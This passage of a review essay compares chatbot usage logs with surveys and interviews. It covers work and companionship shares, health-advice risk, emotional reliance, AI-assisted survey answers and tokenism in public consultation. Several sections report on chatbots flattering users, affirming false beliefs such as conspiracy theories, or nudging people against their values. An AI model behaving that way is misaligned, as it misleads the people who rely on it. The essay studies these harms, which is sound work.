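| Programming | About a sixth, including other technical work | 4.2% |

Claude's users seem to do more work and programming than ChatGPT's, but the Claude column counts conversations and the ChatGPT column counts messages. Suppose 5 of every 100 conversations are long talks with a chatbot companion, at 40 messages each, and the other 95 are quick requests of 4 messages each. Companionship then makes up 5% of conversations but 34% of messages. If people who discuss their relationships with ChatGPT write more messages than average, the topic's share of conversations is smaller than the 2% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues found.

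Both columns also exclude separate coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where people do much of their programming with AI. In an update on the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI (2026) warns that coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. A falling share of programming in chat logs therefore doesn't mean that people program less with AI.

OpenAI now publishes regular totals under the name Signals. The latest release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (2026) by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers data up to September 2026. The split between work and other uses on consumer accounts followed earlier trends in the first quarter. The fastest-growing tasks at work included creating content and writing health-related documents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a wider range of tasks.

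The Economic Index also shows that what people ask AI about varies with the time of day and the date. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for advice on sleep peak around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Few people would think to mention such uses in a survey about the future of AI.

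### Large hopes and small tasks

When pollsters ask what AI is for, people tend to name large goals. Almost half of the Americans in YouGov's poll put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. In a survey for the Economic Index, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, just over half wanted it to take over tedious tasks, and about a third hoped everyone would share the gains. When they used Claude for work, though, the most common outputs were reports, explanations and draft emails.

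This contrast is partly one of scale. A scientist looking for a cancer drug may ask Claude to fix a chart, and a model that reads the conversation will record the chart but not the search for a drug. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap within science. In 207,049 research sessions, data analysis was the task in 33.7% of those with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code. Surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis among the activities that matter for results. They may do more of that work away from the chatbot. Analysis may also take many short sessions for every one spent on a good idea.

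Participants in Particip-AI proposed far more uses for their personal lives than for their jobs, and actual use is similar, since most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work. This supports Mun and colleagues' complaint that developers focus too much on business. Claude's weekday logs alone would provide much less support for it.

### How often harm appears in conversations

Groups of similar conversations are a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is, for reasons that Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains to outside researchers who use the company's tool. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a fault even where there was none. The summaries also exaggerate, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different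 groups. The 94% accuracy figure applies only to topics, not to judgements about a user's feelings or the model's behaviour. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used ratings in this way to look for conversations in which Claude might weaken a person's control over their own life. They call this disempowerment potential and distinguish three forms: a conversation may lead someone to believe things that aren't true, to adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or to act against their values. The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to lead someone to false beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe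 potential to lead someone to act against their values, according to Tech Digest. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user.

In the sample, these rates correspond to roughly 1,150, 250 and 5,000 conversations. One person may have had several of these conversations, so the number of people can't be worked out from these figures. The figures also don't measure actual harm, because the researchers could see that a user had asked the AI to write a romantic message word for word, but usually not whether the user sent it. In a few conversations, users came back and expressed regret at sending such a message, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

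Rates this low are also very sensitive to mistakes by the rating model. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of the 1,150 cases of potential false belief would be errors, and the true rate would be about 1 in 3,700. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is a strong reason to study logs as well as complaints, since a person who is pleased that a chatbot confirmed a conspiracy theory won't report being harmed. The share of conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could see this trend only in rated conversations, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

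The rates are much higher for health advice. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. Google's Gemini, a language model from a different company, scored each answer about health from 1 to 7 for safety. The researchers called a conversation high-risk if any health answer in it scored 3 or less.

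| Denominator | Number | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 15,555 | About 22% |
| All donated conversations | 202,590 | About 1.7% |
| Users | 1,252 | 52% to 62%, depending on the country, had at least one |

The first two percentages combine the published rates for each country and describe the same 3,400 or so conversations. A company that wanted to reassure the public could quote the second, and a critic could quote the third. A modest risk per conversation reaches most users because they use AI repeatedly. Someone who has five health conversations, each with a one in five chance of being high-risk, has about a 67% chance of at least one high-risk conversation (1 − 0.8⁵).

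Risk depends on what people ask as well as how much they use AI. Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. The rate rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although people may have asked the better models harder questions.

One of the researchers read a sample and found a specific failing, such as an unsafe dose, in all 128 conversations that the model had labelled high-risk. That check can't reveal dangerous answers the model missed, and no clinician scored the answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as measures of risk, not of actual harm. The rates also can't show whether users would have been better off without ChatGPT, since a parent who lives hours from a clinic might otherwise get worse advice from a neighbour or no advice at all.

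Logs could replace some very rough guesses about rarer, more serious harms. For example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a range of about 10,000 to 110,000 cases from incident records on chatbots and self-harm in 2025. After they removed duplicates and reports that combined many people's experiences, three individual cases remained, which they counted as four harms. A company could narrow the estimated range by checking a random sample of its conversations about suicide and publishing how many it had checked.

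### Effects outside the conversation

When Anthropic introduced its AI interviewer, it acknowledged that it needed to ask people directly how they used Claude's answers and how they felt about them. Many benefits come after the conversation. In the company's interviews, a freelancer in the United States credited Claude with helping to find the right diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. The logs would show only a conversation about health, because the appointment and the treatment happened elsewhere. Harm can be just as hard to see in the logs. If a chatbot misreads a tenancy agreement, the tenant may find out only when the landlord keeps the deposit.

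AI can affect people who took no part in the recorded conversations, such as someone who receives a love letter written by a chatbot, or a job applicant rejected by software who may never have used a chatbot. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) drew up 14 categories of harm that a program can look for in a chat. They left out job losses, unequal access and environmental harm because a single conversation generally can't establish them.

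Logs also contain nothing from people who avoid AI, and a company seldom has a list of those people. A university can at least identify students who don't use its AI tools, because it has enrolment records. Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel (2026), in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education*, compared these records at a distance-learning university with the logs of its AI study assistant. In February 2025, 44,035 of 76,485 students used the assistant. The other 42% may have disliked AI, but they may also have been ill, on holiday, writing a thesis or taking a course that didn't offer the assistant, and researchers would have to ask them to find out.

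Conversation records are especially likely to miss people who worry about what companies do with their data. These people may leave out personal details, delete their chats or refuse permission to use them. The 2025 study of ChatGPT excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. The Reddit user who feared that old therapy conversations would leak had deleted the account, so a later study of the logs might have missed both the conversations and the user's fear of a leak.

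Some harms build up over many conversations or across several products, but Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, for privacy reasons. A person who asks one chatbot whether to leave a marriage, and then asks a companion app the same question every night, would appear in the two companies' logs as two unrelated users.

Complete conversation histories from one product partly solve this problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored the health answers after giving the model what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice, which had been rated among the safest, was now rated among the riskiest, because a workout that suits most people can injure someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

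### Who gets to study the logs

Companies hold most of the logs and decide which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages publication, since rivals could learn from the data who a company's users are. OpenAI lets anyone reuse its Signals data, but these are totals in categories that OpenAI chose. Companies' figures on consumer use usually exclude business accounts, so they cover little of the AI use at large employers.

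In the spring of 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

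The groups were free to publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It altered or removed less than 5% of the material in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groupings.

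The outside teams were more independent than Anthropic's staff, but they couldn't read the conversations. If Claude applied the word "consequential" too broadly, the Stanford team had no direct way to notice. All three groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories with Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing.

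WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, are the main open alternatives to company logs. They are valuable for testing classification methods because anyone can check the results against the original text. They are less useful for estimating how most people use AI, because WildChat contains many requests for image-generator prompts and many people in the LMSYS collection were testing what the models could do.

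Donated chat histories let researchers follow the same person over time and link conversations to age and gender. They come only from people willing to share their chats, often for money, so they probably underrepresent people with the most to hide. Other studies pair logs with questionnaires, such as Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which covered about 2,000 Claude users.

A browser extension can collect conversations without the chatbot company's help. Elangovan and colleagues built one that uses a model from a different company to check each exchange and warns the user about problems such as flattery or invented facts. In principle, such a tool could follow a person from one chatbot to another. They tested it on 45 frequent users for two weeks. The warnings affected what some of them wrote, and one participant put less emotion into prompts after seeing how often the chatbot flattered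 them. Researchers who wanted only to measure harm would have to hide the warnings and then decide what to do when the tool detected someone in danger.

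## Where people's accounts and usage records can be compared directly

A few research teams have collected people's accounts of how they use AI along with records of that use. When the two disagree, people may have misremembered or hidden something, but there are other possible explanations.

### Working with AI or handing over the work

Anthropic (2025) tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. It recruited them through platforms for paid online tasks, but all of them had another main job. Of these professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, in which a person and the AI work on a task together. The other 35% described automation, in which the AI does the task directly. When Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude the same way, 47% were augmentation and 49% were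 automation.

The company suggests five possible explanations:

- The interviewees may differ from Claude's users.
- Conversations may look more automated than the work really is, because people may rewrite Claude's output after the chat ends.
- People may use different companies' chatbots for different tasks.
- What people report may differ from what they do.
- Professionals may see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest.

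The interviews give some support to the last two. Among the general workforce, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker did not tell colleagues about using it. People in that position have a reason to present AI as a helper. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions, and one artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

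But the figures could differ even if everyone reported accurately, because 65% is a share of people and 47% is a share of conversations. Suppose 65 people use AI only for augmentation and have 10 conversations each, while 35 use it only for automation and have 20 each. The first group has 650 conversations and the second has 700, so 48% of the conversations are augmentation. People who automate may well have more conversations, since each one takes them little effort.

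Asking people about AI's main role also hides mixed use. If everyone has the same number of chats, and the 65 people collaborate with AI in 70% of theirs while the other 35 do so in 10%, then 49% of all chats are augmentation. To measure misreporting, Anthropic would have to interview a group of users, classify the same users' conversations, and calculate both results for each person.

### Survey answers linked to conversations

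Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, linked survey answers to conversations to study emotional use. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, surveyed people who talk to ChatGPT aloud and received 4,076 responses in November 2024. OpenAI could match each response to the person's account. A language model then checked the conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name.

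The comparison covered only about 400 people, all heavy users who had answered the survey and mostly spoke English with ChatGPT. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" sought support, expressed affection and attributed human qualities to ChatGPT in a larger share of their conversations. The survey answers therefore match the logs on which groups use ChatGPT more emotionally, but they may not match for each person, since someone can regard ChatGPT as a friend without ever saying anything affectionate to it.

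Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed a typical sign of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a small number showed it in more than half. An average across all users would hide this group.

The study also shows that logs can be misleading when people choose how they use a product. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the team randomly assigned people to voice or text in a 28-day trial, it found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud, not because talking aloud makes people more emotional.

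The estimated share of companionship use on the companion service Character.AI depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users, 237 of whom also donated chats.

| Measure | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% | Survey respondents |
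| Described their chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% | Survey respondents |
| Had at least one conversation classified as companionship | 92.9% | People who donated chats |

The table doesn't show that most users concealed their real motive, because someone who came for entertainment and grew fond of a character can truthfully choose entertainment as the main reason. The last measure requires only one conversation classified as companionship, and donors supplied an average of about 20 conversations each. If each conversation had a one in eight chance of being classified that way, someone with 20 conversations would have a 93% chance of at least one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a romantic scene can be part of a story the user is writing with the chatbot.

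They also report that 47.8% of people whose main reason was not companionship had a companionship conversation, but this figure looks wrong. It is consistent with the 92.9% figure only if at least 86% of the donors had chosen companionship as their main reason, which is unlikely when 11.8% of all respondents did.

### Complete histories and shared phones

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. In a survey, 45% of them said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, while 10.1% of the conversations in their histories were about health. These figures are compatible, because someone who asks about a rash once a month does use ChatGPT for medical advice, even if few of their conversations are about health.

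The researchers had GPT-4o label each turn (one message and its reply) by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. It labelled 14.2% of all turns as companionship. For the average participant, the share was only 9.1% in mid-2025, even after rising. The overall share is probably higher because people who treat ChatGPT as a companion send more messages.

By mid-2025, nearly 70% of participants had at least one companionship turn in a given month. This figure is very sensitive to labelling errors because participants averaged about 117 turns a month. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled just 1% of turns as companionship, someone with that many turns who never treated ChatGPT as a companion would still have a 69% chance of being counted that month. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels for these roles, only 72% were correct. The monthly figure had risen from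 about 40% in May 2024, but it would also rise if people sent more messages, because each message is another chance for a companionship label.

Logs can also misidentify who used the system. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who could ask a chatbot questions through WhatsApp. In a survey, 77.4% said they consulted it for information about teaching. According to the logs, 53% used it on at least one day in every 30, on average.

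Some teachers may have exaggerated their use, since their employer, a non-profit school network, ran the survey. But a teacher who used the chatbot every two months would count as a user in the survey and not in the 53%. Also, 40% of respondents said they had lent their phones to other teachers to use the chatbot. The logs count the borrower's questions as the owner's, so they overstate the owner's use and leave out the borrower's.

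Björkegren and colleagues draw on the logs to show that teachers use the chatbot more often than web search. The figure for search comes from the survey, in which only 25% of teachers reported using it for teaching at least monthly. If teachers exaggerated their use of search as well, the real gap is larger than the study reports.

### How well people estimate their own use

Media researchers have compared self-reports with logs for much longer, mainly for phones. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no such relationship. At 0.38, self-reports account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38²).

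A correlation can't show whether people get the amount right, because everyone could overestimate by exactly one hour and the correlation would still be 1. Parry and colleagues therefore also compared averages, and found that the average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed percentage.

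People may report their usage more accurately when asked about a recent period. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the answers of 495 adolescents with records from a tracking app on their phones. The app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. Participants reported an average of 1.44 hours when asked about the past year and 1.63 when asked just after the tracking period. Because these are averages, individuals may still have made large errors that cancelled out. Surveys about chatbots could ask about the past week instead of typical use, although chatbot use may be easier or harder to remember than time on social media.

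For problematic use, such as compulsive scrolling, the correlation between questionnaire scores and logs was only 0.25. The questionnaires and the logs measure different things, so the low correlation doesn't show that people are bad at recognising a problem. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* that addiction is defined by the harm it causes, not by the amount of use. A nurse who watches videos for three hours after a night shift may be fine, while a student who can't stop after one hour may fail an exam.

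Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. They then examined the viewing histories of 107 participants. Users in the highly likely group watched for longer and kept coming back during the day, but a program trained on the histories was only moderately good at identifying them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.55. A program would get that score if, for example, it found 55% of the users in this group and 55% of the people it picked belonged to the group.

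Logs have errors too. Parry and colleagues mention background apps being counted as active use and gaps in coverage. Logs are still the better source for how often someone used a given product.

### AI-written answers in paid surveys

Donated chat histories can also show whether people answered a survey themselves. Particip-AI and many other surveys about AI recruit participants through Prolific, where a respondent could have a chatbot do some of the work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often this happens.

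Researchers compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records of completed Prolific tasks, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. When someone had used ChatGPT during a task, the researchers used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT's output had contributed to an answer. They also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked roughly a fifth of the workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and gave the rest a list experiment.

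In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list are true for them, but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive one. Only some people's lists include that statement; the lists are otherwise the same. If the average count is 1.64 with the statement and 1.50 without it, about 14% of people have done what it describes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who said they had ever used AI on a study, when asked directly | 11% |
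| Workers who had done so, according to the list experiment | 14% |
| Workers whose ChatGPT histories showed it at least once | 68% |
| Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

The 68% comes from people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so it should be higher than the survey figures, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408, about 43% of all surveyed workers would have used AI on a study (0.63 × 0.68), even if none of the others had. That is at least three times what either survey method found.

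Shame doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference, because hiding individual answers raised the figure only from 11% to 14%, which could be chance. Forgetting is a more likely explanation. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 tasks each. Over that many tasks, someone who used ChatGPT on one in 1,000 would have an 83% chance of using it at least once, and might easily forget. Respondents may also not have counted looking up a single fact as using AI to complete a study. Some of the 68% may be due to labelling errors, since one wrong label is enough to count a worker as an AI user.

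For researchers who use such platforms, the 1% is the more relevant figure. In a survey like Particip-AI, which had 295 participants, about three submissions would have had some help from ChatGPT. The help is often limited to part of a submission, since 40% of the affected submissions involved a single exchange with the chatbot. Three submissions would hardly change a result for the whole sample, but they could distort a result about a harm that only a few people named.

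The 1% is an average over many kinds of study, so the rate in a particular survey can be much higher. AI assistance was more common in tasks that took longer or paid more. Kieslich and colleagues, who had promised bonuses for the stories they collected, suspected AI use in 17 of the 156 they received. Multiple-choice surveys can be affected too, because 53% of the affected submissions included AI help with choices, ratings or other fixed-type answers.

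The top 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of AI assistance would have been 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend checking workers' records across many studies as well as individual answers. Rejection is currently little deterrent, since researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. These included all 60 that they had ruled on where the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

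The true rate could be higher than 1%, because three-quarters of the 408 workers also used another chatbot more than once a month and the researchers didn't have those histories. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than other workers to use it on a study.

### Emotional reliance in surveys and interviews

Emotional reliance on chatbots has come up in every kind of research, so it shows how far different sources can be combined. Particip-AI, by Mun and colleagues, includes overreliance on AI and social isolation among its categories of harm. How often people named these harms depends on the uses they chose, since someone who imagined an invoicing tool had little reason to write about isolation.

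Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users, and 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit. Most of them had experienced it. Emotional dependence came up in 12% of the interviews. Of all the interviewees, 5% had seen it in themselves or someone else, and another 7% expected it. One graduate student had told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "having an emotional affair".

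The link between support and dependence was the strongest between any benefit and its matching harm in these interviews. 22% of interviewees raised at least one of the two, so about 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22), three times as many as expected by chance. People who value the support may be the ones who notice its dangers. Some people may also be more willing to talk about their feelings, and so more likely to raise both topics.

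In the company's poll of Americans, AI as a therapist and a cure for loneliness was the least popular of the 17 hopes, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Respondents could choose only three hopes, so someone who would welcome companionship from a chatbot may have chosen other hopes, such as a cure for cancer. The ranking therefore can't show how many people want emotional support from AI or how many already get it.

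Other polls have asked about actual use. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 5% of Americans had used AI for companionship. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 14% said they had talked with AI for companionship. The wording may explain part of the difference, because talking with AI for companionship sounds like less of a commitment than using it for companionship. But YouGov's figure for personal advice was also higher, at 25% compared with Quinnipiac's 15%, so the two polls may have reached different kinds of people.

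### Three figures of 14% that measure different things

The table puts these results next to those from Reddit posts and ChatGPT histories.

| Source | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Particip-AI | Overreliance and isolation are among the harms named | 295 people, each imagining one use |
| Anthropic's interviews | 16% mentioned support, 12% dependence; 5% had seen dependence | 80,508 volunteers who use Claude |
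| Anthropic's poll | Therapy and relief from loneliness came last among 17 hopes | 51,993 Americans with three choices each |
| Quinnipiac University | 5% had used AI for companionship | Americans |
| YouGov | 14% had talked with AI for companionship | Americans |
| Rowe and colleagues | 14% involved psychological distress | 575,000 Reddit posts that a model classed as being about AI harm |
| Karnam and colleagues | 14.2% treated ChatGPT as a companion | Turns in 300 people's ChatGPT histories |

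Three of the results are about 14%, but they measure different things and so don't confirm one another. YouGov's figure is a share of people, most of whom may have had a pleasant chat. The Reddit figure is a share of posts, most of which were complaints, and about 30% of those posts may not have been about AI harm. Psychological distress also covers much more than reliance, including fear of what AI will do to society. The figure from ChatGPT histories is a share of turns and includes role-play, which made up 43% of companionship conversations.

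The results can't be ranked by size either. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 50 of them (5%) rely on it emotionally.

- Each of the 50 sends 300 messages a month, half of them to the chatbot as a companion. The other 950 send 100 messages each, all about other things. Companionship then makes up about 7% of messages.
- All 1,000 give interviews. Of the 50, 25 mention dependence. So do 95 of the others, who have seen it in a relative or fear it. Dependence comes up in 12% of interviews.
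- Seven of the 50 post about their distress on a forum, and 43 other users post about bugs and wrong answers. Distress makes up 14% of the complaints.

The figures of 5%, 7%, 12% and 14% are all correct, and all describe the same 50 people. They can also change independently. If the other 950 users start sending twice as many messages, companionship's share of messages falls to less than 4%, even though nobody relies on the chatbot any less.

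None of these percentages shows whether relying on a chatbot makes people worse off. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. But people with few close friends or relatives were also more likely to use it for companionship, so loneliness may have come first. Among all users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so a study that measured only screen time would have missed the lower well-being among people who used it mainly for companionship.

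The 28-day trial by Phang and colleagues comes closer to testing cause and effect, because the team randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different topics. By the end, the 981 people who completed it were less lonely on average but socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and showed more signs of dependence. However, participants chose how much to use it beyond the required five minutes a day, and those who had less social contact at the start used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

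A stronger trial would recruit people who were about to start using an AI companion and ask a randomly chosen half to wait a few months. Researchers could then compare how lonely the two groups were and how often they saw their friends, and use the chat logs of those who didn't wait to see which kinds of conversation came before a change in either.

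## Whether being consulted gives people a say

A chat log can show that someone talks to an AI companion every night. If the company plans to withdraw the companion, the log won't contain that person's objection unless they type it into the chat. A survey or workshop gives them a chance to say what should happen, but critics have argued for years that such answers seldom affect what companies decide.

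### Why ask people at all

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish two reasons for involving people: it leads to better products or policies, and people ought to have a part in decisions that affect them. If only the first reason mattered, a company with good enough usage logs could stop asking people, but the second would still apply even if the logs were perfect.

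People who take part in a discussion can change their minds. Someone may be happy for a chatbot to remember everything until another participant points out that a divorce lawyer could use those memories against them. People can also say what matters most to them, which often differs from what they do most. A person may ask for recipes every day and for help with a benefits appeal only once, yet want the company to improve its advice on appeals first. If a company has publicly promised to answer participants, they can complain when it doesn't.

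People can also refuse to share their data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the community then kept the recordings from companies and insisted that any technology built with them primarily benefit Māori. The community could enforce this because it held the data. Chatbot users are in a weaker position because the company holds their conversations.

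### The charge of tokenism

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), the lowest rungs give people no real influence, the middle ones (informing, consultation and placation) can be token gestures, and the top ones put citizens in control. *The Right to AI* places most AI users no higher than informing or consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also counts user surveys and one-off consultations as token participation unless they give people an enforceable right to influence the result. Particip-AI is consultation by this standard, since no developer has to act on its participants' judgments.

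Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing". Birhane and colleagues use the term for efforts that are wrongly described as participatory, are poorly carried out, or use participants' voices to support aims someone else has already chosen.

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research projects that described their approach to designing AI as participatory.

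| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| Researchers asked about preferences or values | 68 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants influenced the AI model itself | 8 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers included only papers about designing an AI system. If residents had rejected AI at the first meeting, the project would probably not have produced such a paper. But the researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects, and they said that participants could often discuss only how to deploy AI, not whether to.

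AI companies don't seem to have given participants more power. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people from AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that participation was expensive and scattered across each company, and that it gave participants no power to decide anything. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) argues that people need agency as well as informed consent, and cites work by Corbett and colleagues as an example of participation where people were informed and consented but lacked agency.

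Some practitioners reply that a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Participatory AI*, that involving the public badly is worse than not involving it. Much depends on what the sponsor claims afterwards. Two hours spent fixing a confusing screen are useful, as long as the company calls them user testing and doesn't say the public helped govern its AI.

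Governments also consult people without showing that they listened. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI that drew 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, and found little sign that officials responded to what people had told them. The paper criticises the low numbers, but officials would struggle to closely read submissions from even 1% of Australians, or about 260,000 people. A narrow range of respondents is a bigger problem. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 submissions came from academia.

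Participants may care more about having a decision explained to them than about getting their way. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people's willingness to accept an outcome depended more on whether it seemed justified and transparent than on whether they agreed with it. Participants who could neither express their views nor see how others had voted described the process as hollow. Sponsors therefore have a good reason to explain why they reject a proposal. But a persuasive explanation could also win acceptance from people who had no influence on the decision.

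### A public vote on AI risks

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most. The sample matched census figures for age, gender, income and region. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which meant it promised to attend a discussion, consider the results and respond to them, but not to adopt any of them.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time about what to ensure so that AI is safe for the public, and chose the one they preferred. They could also add their own. The paper ranks the statements by how often they won and lost. The table paraphrases some of them.

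| Rank out of 136 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | People understand how AI works and don't rely too much on something they don't understand |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society |
| 4 | AI helps people and doesn't hurt them |
| 8 | Nobody uses AI models to spread misinformation |
| 22 | There is a plan to understand the harms of new tools after their release |
| 135 | AI models can speak as freely as people |
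| 136 | AI can run wild without regulation |

The organisers wrote 92 of the statements and participants wrote 44, yet the top five all came from participants. If authorship made no difference, the probability of this would be

(44/136) × (43/135) × (42/134) × (41/133) × (40/132) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. Statements that participants added late probably received fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely, so the true probability is somewhat higher. Still, the result suggests that participants thought of priorities, or ways of expressing them, that the organisers had missed.

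The winning statement combines two ideas, so people could have voted for it because they wanted better public education about AI or because they feared dependence on chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project treated its win as evidence of concern about overreliance, but the vote can't show which idea people supported.

The organisers also concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. This may be partly because broad statements, such as that AI should help people, are easier to agree with. In the ranking by Moreira and colleagues, people similarly placed human rights above removing bias from hiring.

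One participant wrote that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers removed this statement because they couldn't act on it. This was practical, since the exercise was meant to find risks that researchers could test for, but it left participants unable to vote against having AI at all. The vote therefore shows which kind of AI governance people preferred, but it can't show how many would have preferred no AI.

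Six participants later met OpenAI. The organisers had chosen them from among the first to volunteer, so they didn't represent the other 994. But they could explain what they meant by overreliance. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another learned at the meeting that talking to a chatbot doesn't generally teach it anything.

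The Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations:

1. Monitor the effects of AI systems after release.
2. Develop tests for overreliance.
3. Show that companies enforce their rules on acceptable use.
4. Share data on how people use AI in practice.
5. Explain AI systems in language the public can understand.
6. Create forums for public input and give them influence.

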